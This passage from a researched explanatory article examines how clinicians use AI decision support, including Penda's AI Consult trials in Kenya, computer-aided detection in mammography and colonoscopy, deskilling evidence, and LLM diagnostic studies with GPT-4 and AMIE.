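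Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, judged them generally good and began a campaign to get clinicians to use them. They told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their colleagues', and many were surprised. Respected clinicians at each site coached their peers weekly, and training sessions covered real cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, so an alert about a prescription could appear after the patient had received the medicine.

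The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among clinicians without it. The best tenth of clinicians went from leaving 20% of visits in red to almost none. The worst tenth got worse again toward the end of the study, perhaps because they had lost interest in the tool.

Coaching probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the study can't isolate its effect because Penda was also making the software faster and more reliable during the induction month. Clinicians in March therefore had a better tool as well as more encouragement. The measure also becomes less reliable once managers rank clinicians by how often they clear red alerts, because clinicians then have an incentive to edit the record until the alert goes away, whether or not the patient's care changes.

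Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, since a first check reflects what the clinician wrote before receiving feedback on that part of the visit. They found the same pattern for treatment alone, so fuller histories do not account for the whole fall.

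It is less clear whether the clinicians became better at diagnosis and treatment, better at writing notes that GPT-4o doesn't flag, or both. A good test would be to turn the alerts off and see whether the improvement lasted. This would also check whether the clinicians had lost skill, as some colonoscopy research suggests doctors can after working with AI.

### What the colors were worth

An alert can help only if it tends to appear in visits with problems. To test whether the alerts did, the researchers compared the final color in each category with the physicians' ratings of the same visits.

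| Share of visits with an error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For diagnosis, visits left in red had errors more than twice as often as visits left in green. The colors for history and treatment followed the same pattern, but the colors for tests did not predict errors. This is a serious gap in a tool meant to catch omissions, because a missing test, like the ECG in the running example, is one of the simplest omissions to describe.

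Physicians found a diagnostic error in about one in five visits that ended with a green check mark for diagnosis. Some of these were probably differences of opinion, given how often the raters disagreed. But a clinician could easily read the check mark as approval, which may lead to more automation omission errors than showing nothing would.

### Reports of harm

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten-week study, five about patients in the comparison group and seven about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. Penda's clinical team reviewed them and found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

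Two of the patients died. One was a young adult in the comparison group who came in with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The software generated several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician never saw them because the software was running in shadow mode. The other was an infant in the AI Consult group with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. Several red alerts recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen.

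It is unclear whether the infant's clinician ignored correct red alerts or never saw them. The case happened early in the induction period, when red alerts did not always appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable, but it isn't certain that acting on the alerts would have saved either patient.

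The tool missed the problem in three other cases in the AI Consult group: a wrong diagnosis of peptic ulcer in a child, a medicine unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* that the clinician overlooked. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups, and staff may have filed them unevenly.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the independent test. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analyzing the trial. The trial was less independent of Penda than of OpenAI, because several authors worked at Penda and two of them held stock options in the company.

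The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing each patient's group, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted.

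Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but neither result shows a clear effect.

The likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups attended different clinics. In this invented example, alerts reduce failures at both of two clinics:

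| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With alerts | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |
| Without alerts | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The alerts look harmful in the combined column only because most patients in the alert group went to Clinic A, where treatment fails more often in both groups. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion, and the trial's adjustment does something similar across all 16 clinics.

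The mix of clinics also differed widely between the real groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult but only 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the patients with it and 13% of those without. The trial paper doesn't explain the reversal or list failure rates by clinic, so this account is an inference. It fits the clinic-level estimates, which favored AI Consult at 14 of 16 sites, but those estimates are weaker support than they seem because the statistical model pulls each clinic's result toward the overall average.

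The adjusted result is the better guide to the tool's effect, but reports of it can mislead. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the reduction in the adjusted odds of failure, while the number of failures was slightly higher with AI Consult.

### What the trial could not detect

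The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool whose advice clinicians are free to ignore. The adjusted estimate is equivalent to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting a reduction of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take around 40,000 patients, more than four times as many as it enrolled.

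Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events, and Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU it would need about 139,000. The trial therefore offers some reassurance that the tool doesn't often cause serious harm, but it can't rule out rare harms.

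Part of the difficulty is that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that better reasoning about conditions that clear up by themselves may barely change outcomes. But a missed diagnosis of high blood pressure might cause harm years after a 14-day follow-up ends.

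Several features of the trial may also have narrowed the difference between the groups. It began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, in the same network of clinics, so some clinical officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult for weeks and may have applied what they learned from its alerts. Officers in both groups worked side by side and could share advice. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, so there may have been less room for improvement than in an ordinary clinic. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, although the earlier study had found the clearest benefits after Penda introduced coaching.

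### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

The trial also examined clinicians' reliance on the alerts more directly than most studies do. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 (91.8%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The panel then judged how far the clinician had followed each alert and whether that response was justified.

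| Clinician's response | Alerts | Responses the panel judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
| Did not follow | 232 | 214 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 716 (72%) |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified responses, clinicians followed the alert only partly or not at all. This is strong evidence of under-reliance. It also suggests that making clinicians acknowledge a pop-up isn't enough to prevent it, since every red alert required that.

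The size of the problem is hard to state because the middle row, partial compliance, is so large. In the earlier formula for flags, *a* (the share of correct flags that lead to a fix) would be about 0.2 if only full compliance counts, and close to 0.8 if partial compliance counts too. A clinician who orders the recommended test but keeps the wrong prescription has fixed part of the problem, but the panel's categories do not show how much.

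The panel may also have judged the clinicians too harshly. It worked from the written record, while the clinician had examined the patient and might have had good reasons that weren't in the notes. In the 2025 study's survey, one clinician complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others said it exaggerated simple conditions or did not follow Kenyan guidelines. The panel also saw the model's recommendation, which could have anchored its view of what the clinician should have done.

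These findings do not rule out over-reliance. Only 42 of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, too few to show reliably how clinicians respond to bad advice. The review also covered only red alerts, so it missed any visits where a green check mark reassured a clinician who was making a mistake. To find those errors, reviewers would have to examine visits that produced no warning.

### Better care or better notes?

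In the same trial, the panel rated notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 1.71 times for their treatment plan. In two randomized comparisons, this trial and the 2025 study, physicians preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool.

The ratings are hard to interpret because physicians based them on what clinicians wrote. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. A longer note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. In the trial, clinicians could also copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so a reviewer might have credited a clinician for the model's words. Hiding which group a note came from doesn't solve this, because reviewers still see the extra length and any copied text.

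Researchers can avoid the problem by using evidence that doesn't depend on the clinician's notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate LLM support at two Nigerian clinics. In the Kenyan trial, no second physician examined the patients, but the researchers counted specific diagnoses and prescriptions, which are harder to improve just by wording the notes better.

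Those counts show little change. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with AI Consult and 5.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose malnutrition in young children, and their use of antibiotics for fever was no more accurate. They also identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had helped clinicians diagnose diabetes in some patients who would otherwise have been counted as at risk, but this is untested. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The high blood pressure result is firmer because it covers more than 5,000 adults, and it makes a large increase in diagnoses unlikely.

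Other evidence suggests that some care did change. After adjustment, antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but antibiotic spending doesn't depend on how well clinicians write.

Individual cases also show how an alert can lead to a diagnosis. In one case OpenAI describes, a clinician had recorded only tonsillitis for a patient whose blood test showed anemia. After an alert, the clinician added iron deficiency anemia so the patient could be treated for it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose, whom she was treating for a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened to his heart again and heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist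 later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. She could have ignored the alert, which didn't name the defect, so the diagnosis depended on her opening it and examining the child.

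## What do marks on possible missed findings do in medical imaging?

The Kenyan panel could judge only the alerts that appeared. In breast screening, researchers can also study alerts that should have appeared but didn't, because many cancers that both the radiologist and the software overlook are found before the next screening visit. By the early 2000s, some American clinics were already using computer-aided detection (CADe) to mark suspicious spots on mammograms.

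### Early marks and false alarms

Readers using early computer-aided detection (CADe) were supposed to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks as a second opinion. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) describe one such system, R2 ImageChecker, in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. It had marked about 90% of cancers in earlier tests, but it placed an average of 2.06 marks on each woman's mammograms.

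Nearly all of those marks were false. Among 1,000 women, 6 of whom have cancer, the software would place about 2,060 marks. Even if it marked every cancer in both X-ray views of the breast, only 12 of the marks would be correct.

Marks like these can raise detection just by making readers more suspicious in general. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 difficult cases with and without marks. The marks raised the share of cancers they identified from 32.2% to 42.1%. But when there was no cancer, the marks also raised the share of readings in which radiologists recalled the woman for more tests, from 16.9% to 23.9%. A radiologist could get a similar result without software by recalling more women.

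The area under the curve is one way to measure whether readers judge images better, rather than just more suspiciously. It is the probability that they rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal examination, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Fenton, Taplin and Carney studied computer-aided detection (CADe) in ordinary American practice in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007). They analyzed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which used CADe, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* (2007). After facilities adopted the software, the detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Specificity fell from 90.2% (ITN, 2007), and biopsies became more common. Across all 43 facilities, the area under the curve was 0.871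 with CADe and 0.919 without it.

The seven facilities were a small sample, and some of their readers may still have been learning to use the software. But a 2015 study of digital mammograms by Constance Lehman and colleagues also found that CADe did not improve accuracy.

### Cancers the software did not mark

Alberdi and colleagues studied what readers do when the software fails. They gave 20 British readers 60 sets of mammograms with R2 ImageChecker's marks. Half the women had cancer, and the team deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Of the 30 cancers, the software had marked 10 in the right place, marked 11 only in the wrong place, and left 9 unmarked.

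The readers missed so many cancers that the team gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers to see whether the cases were just hard. The table shows how often each group made the correct decision.

| Type of case | Readers without marks | Readers with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, only the wrong place marked | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
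| No cancer, marks present | 87% | 92% |
| No cancer, no marks | 88% | 94% |

The difficulty of the cases explains only some of the misses. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers with the software still caught only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it, and the extra misses are automation omission errors.

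The team did not assign readers at random, and readers with marks recalled fewer women in every row, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But general reluctance doesn't easily explain why the gap was 25 points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones. The software also failed far more often than it would in a clinic, so the experiment shows what a missing mark can do but not how many cancers readers miss this way in practice.

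The readers had little idea that the software was failing. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire comparing these cases with an earlier trial they had all taken part in. Four of the ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the marks more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could mislead readers in two ways. Readers may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, as the attention theory predicts. Or they may see something odd and decide it's harmless because the software hasn't marked it. In that case they are using a detection tool to classify what they see, which it was not built to do.

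Neither habit is foolish, because when most marks are false, a reader may learn more from a film with no marks than from one with several. Alberdi and colleagues also reanalyzed the earlier trial, in which marks had no effect on the readers' average sensitivity or specificity. With the software, readers who were unsure about a woman without cancer tended to move closer to clearing her. This reassurance can therefore prevent some unnecessary recalls, though it also leads readers to miss some cancers.

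### PRAIM: a tag before the read and an alert after it

Newer software offers that reassurance explicitly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German program, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman.

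The software, Vara MG, scored every examination, but radiologists saw the results only if they used its viewer. It helped them in two ways:

- Before the read, the viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal". Across the study, the software put 56.7% of examinations in this category.
- After the read, if the radiologist had cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, the viewer showed a "safety net" alert. The alert pointed to the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

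The product combines the two designs. The tag gives the radiologist an answer in advance, as a generating tool does, although the only answer it gives is "normal". The safety net is a flagging tool in the strict sense, because it checks the radiologist's own decision.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

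Those figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw data, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 6.0 without it, and recalls were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI support and 38.4 without it. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, and an examination counted as AI-supported if either of its two readers used Vara's. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer for the examinations tagged normal and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, the AI group included fewer cancers than it would have in a fair comparison.

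Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit while still collecting data and had to change their analysis to adjust for which radiologists had read each examination and whether the software had tagged it normal. They also ran a placebo analysis, which should find no difference if the adjustment works. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain. Vara also employed some of the authors.

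### What the safety net found

The safety net gives more direct evidence about flagging because the researchers could follow each alert. The software rated 3,959 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group as suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists had already judged 1,726 of these suspicious, so no alert was needed for them.

The alert appeared in the remaining 2,233, or about one examination in 117. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases (48%). The consensus process led to 541 recalls, and 204 of the women had breast cancer.

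About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, a far better yield than the earlier generation of marks had. The 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but this may be a slight overestimate, because in many examinations only one radiologist used Vara's viewer and the other might have caught the cancer independently.

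Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Until follow-up data arrive, we can't calculate *a* in the earlier formula, the share of correct flags that clinicians act on. The radiologists may have rightly spared women needless tests, or they may have relied too little on the AI.

### What the "normal" tag may have hidden

The tag changed how radiologists worked. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for untagged ones, and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net. Some of this difference is harmless, since the examinations tagged normal were probably easier to read. But Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may also make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman because of automation bias.

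The same bias could make radiologists less likely to notice a cancer, and there is a hint of this in the study's figures. In the AI group, where at least one radiologist could see the tag, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations. In the comparison group, where the software tagged examinations but no one saw the tags, they found 25 among 107,164. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36.

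That evidence is weak because it rests on 45 cancers and makes no adjustment for which radiologists read which examinations. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the tagged women, 1.2% compared with 1.1%, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped checking those examinations. Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found 204, so the software would still have increased the total number detected.

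About 0.6 of the additional cancers found per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts. DCIS sometimes never becomes dangerous, so finding it may have exposed some women to treatment they did not need. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

### MASAI: the best trial evidence

The Swedish MASAI trial avoids PRAIM's main weakness, because a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

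1. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start, both in the worklist and beside the image.
4. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images without them.
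5. The trial told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false.

The marks therefore served as a second opinion and the score as a first opinion. A low score could reassure a radiologist before the first look, much as Vara's tag could. Experiments have shown that wrong AI ratings can sway mammogram readers.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

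| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

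Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise noticeably. This is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works, but weaker evidence that interval cancers became rarer. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial set out to show that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded.

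The sensitivity figures also look better than the interval cancers alone would suggest. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screening-detected and interval cancers, or 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group.

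Chance may account for some of those 65. Others would probably have surfaced later, for example at the next screening round, and some might never have caused trouble. The calculation counts them all as successes for the AI. Hernström and colleagues give some reason for optimism. They found that 53 of the 76 extra cancers detected at screening were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and they found no increase in the mildest grade of in situ cancer. The number of cancers in the next screening round would help show how many of the extra ones doctors had simply found earlier.

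MASAI can't show how much the marks contributed, because the AI group also had risk scores, separate worklists, a second reader for the riskiest tenth, and an instruction to recall most of the top 1%. A trial of the marks alone would need to give both groups the same scores and show the marks to only one.

### The cancers that both miss

A flagging tool helps most when it catches what the clinician would miss, but better software does not necessarily catch more of those cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara that MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and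 45.0% with the older one.

The upgraded software flagged more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of the ones they miss. Some interval cancers are invisible at screening or appear afterwards, so no software could catch them all. But a vendor could truthfully advertise the newer version as more sensitive even if it prevented no additional missed cancers.

One way to limit automation omission errors is to hide the software's result from radiologists while they read, so that a missing mark can't reassure them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the AI served as an independent reader. If its score passed a threshold, the examination went to the consensus conference even when the radiologists had cleared it. Eisemann and colleagues report that AI plus one radiologist in this study found about 4% more cancers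 than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Radiologists can't learn from the marks as they read, but they form their first judgement independently.

### Marking polyps and naming them

Marking a possible finding is more clearly separate from naming it in colonoscopy than in mammography. The doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps (growths on the bowel wall) while withdrawing it. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, while small hyperplastic polyps are usually harmless.

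CADe draws a box around a possible polyp on the live video. Unlike the mammography marks, which appear after a first read, the box appears while the doctor is still searching. CADx classifies a polyp already in view, for example as an adenoma or a hyperplastic polyp. The doctor can use that classification to decide whether to remove the polyp.

Errors by the two tools also have different consequences. A false box from CADe usually just makes the doctor look again, and a missing box matters only if the doctor also overlooks the polyp. A wrong label from CADx can directly affect treatment. In a hypothetical example, a doctor finds 100 small polyps, of which 60 are adenomas and 40 are harmless, and a CADx program correctly labels 90% of the adenomas and 80% of the harmless polyps. A doctor who followed every label would avoid 32 unnecessary removals but leave 6 adenomas in place.

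Trials of CADe usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomized trials and meta-analyses have consistently found higher rates with AI assistance, especially for very small polyps. It also cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps. Tools that mark polyps lead doctors to remove more harmless ones, and tools that name the type of polyp could in principle reduce that number, so the two are partly complementary.

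Results from everyday practice are less consistent. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. This measure is a rough substitute for the adenoma detection rate and doesn't require a laboratory report.

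| | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

CADe raised less experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp by 43% after adjustment (95% confidence interval 11% to 84%), but it did not measurably help experienced doctors. The experienced doctors may have had less to gain or paid less attention to the boxes. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found the system's sound signal disturbing and that false boxes could be tiring.

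Finding more polyps matters only if it prevents cancer. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* concludes that no direct link between AI-assisted detection and fewer cancer deaths has yet been confirmed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to large studies, such as ACCEPT, that could show whether such a link exists.

### When the marks disappear

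Doctors who come to depend on a helpful tool could perform worse without it. The main evidence is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced CADe and some afterwards. The adenoma detection rate in these procedures fell from 28.4% before CADe to 22.4% afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

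That is a large drop, and loss of skill is a plausible cause. But a comparison of two periods can't establish it, because other things, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of older patients and 15% of younger ones, and their skill never changes. If half the patients are older, the detection rate is 27.5%. If the share of older patients later drops to 30%, the rate falls to 22.5%.

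Researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded, such as age. A busier schedule could also lower detection. A stronger study would also measure detection rates over the same two periods for similar doctors who never received the AI, to show whether their rates fell too.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when CADe was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for CADe to draw a box may carry that habit into a procedure without the software. This complacency could fade once the software is gone for good, whereas a doctor who had forgotten how to recognize a flat adenoma would need retraining.

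The Norwegian results are consistent with a temporary habit but don't prove it. Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted colonoscopies while the same doctors were using CADe for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues measured unassisted colonoscopies after taking the software away and found no clear change from the first phase in either group. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more, and two found about the same number.

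The lack of a clear change does not rule out a loss of skill, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp. That would lower their rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. For the less experienced doctors, data from the third phase were limited, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies. They also gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

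The Polish result is relevant to clinics where the software runs only in some rooms or is briefly unavailable, while the Norwegian result is relevant to clinics that stop using it altogether. To distinguish lost skill from lost attention, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without CADe for several months, then have both groups work without it for long enough to see whether any gap between them closes.

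## How accurate are clinicians when the AI generates the diagnosis?

A program that labels polyps chooses between a few categories for something the doctor has already found. In general medicine, a tool that generates diagnoses has to choose among hundreds of diseases, based on the history and findings the clinician types in. An LLM used this way usually returns a ranked list of diagnoses, a sentence or two of reasoning for each, and some suggested tests. The clinician can then ask follow-up questions, such as which test would best distinguish gastritis from a heart attack.

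Researchers usually score a list of diagnoses by top-1 accuracy (the correct diagnosis comes first) or top-10 accuracy (it appears among the first ten). With a reasoning rubric, they award points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. If the woman with upper abdominal pain is having a heart attack and the answer lists it fourth, the answer is wrong by top-1 accuracy, correct by top-10 accuracy, and could earn most of the points on a rubric. So a 70% on one measure can't be compared with a 70% on another.

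### GPT-4 with doctors and without them

The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used a rubric to score doctors' work. It gave 50 American doctors, about half of them fully trained and the rest residents, an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to use GPT-4, through the ordinary ChatGPT website, along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other 25 had only their usual resources. The cases described real patients and had never been released publicly, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them.

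For each case, doctors wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the answers. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

The researchers also gave GPT-4 alone each of the six cases three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%. It scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it (interval 2 to 30). The interval is wide partly because the model's score is based on 18 answers to six cases.

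This result is from late 2023, and OpenAI has replaced the model several times since. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the confidence interval rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. The main score would also barely reflect an improvement in the final diagnosis, which earned at most 2 points, about a tenth of the total. A doctor who listed both gastritis and heart attack for our patient, argued well for each, ordered an ECG and then settled on gastritis could still score about 90%. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right (0.9 to 4.0), which could be chance but leans toward a benefit.

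Some of the same researchers ran a second trial, on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked on five cases, again with or without GPT-4. This time doctors scored higher with GPT-4 (43.0%) than without it (35.7%), according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a *Nature Medicine* comment whose supplement tabulates eight such studies. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the doctors who used it.

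### Lists for the hardest cases

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) scored lists of diagnoses instead. They tested AMIE, a Google LLM tuned for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which also supplied INTERNIST-1's test cases. The study used a second-opinion workflow in which two of its 20 clinicians read each case and each listed diagnoses without help. Both then revised their lists using search engines and reference works, and one of them could also question AMIE.

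| | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Clinicians using AMIE listed the correct diagnosis about 7 percentage points more often than those using ordinary search, but ranked it first less than 1 point more often. Helping clinicians think of the right disease is roughly the benefit Isabel's developers had wanted from a reminder. Lists were also longer with AMIE, with a median of eight diagnoses compared with seven for search.

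The table understates AMIE's effect in one respect. With AMIE, clinicians added the correct diagnosis to their list in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of 21 percentage points. With search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12, a net gain of 8 points. The final gap between AMIE and search is smaller than the difference between these gains because the clinicians assigned to AMIE happened to start with worse lists, though this also gave them more room to improve.

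AMIE's accuracy stayed at 59% when McDuff and colleagues counted only as many of its diagnoses as the clinician had written for the same case, so longer lists don't fully explain why it outscored clinicians. It also worked without the images and tables that clinicians could see. Memorized cases don't seem to explain much either, since AMIE's top-10 accuracy was still 55.4% on the 56 cases that did not overlap with its training text.

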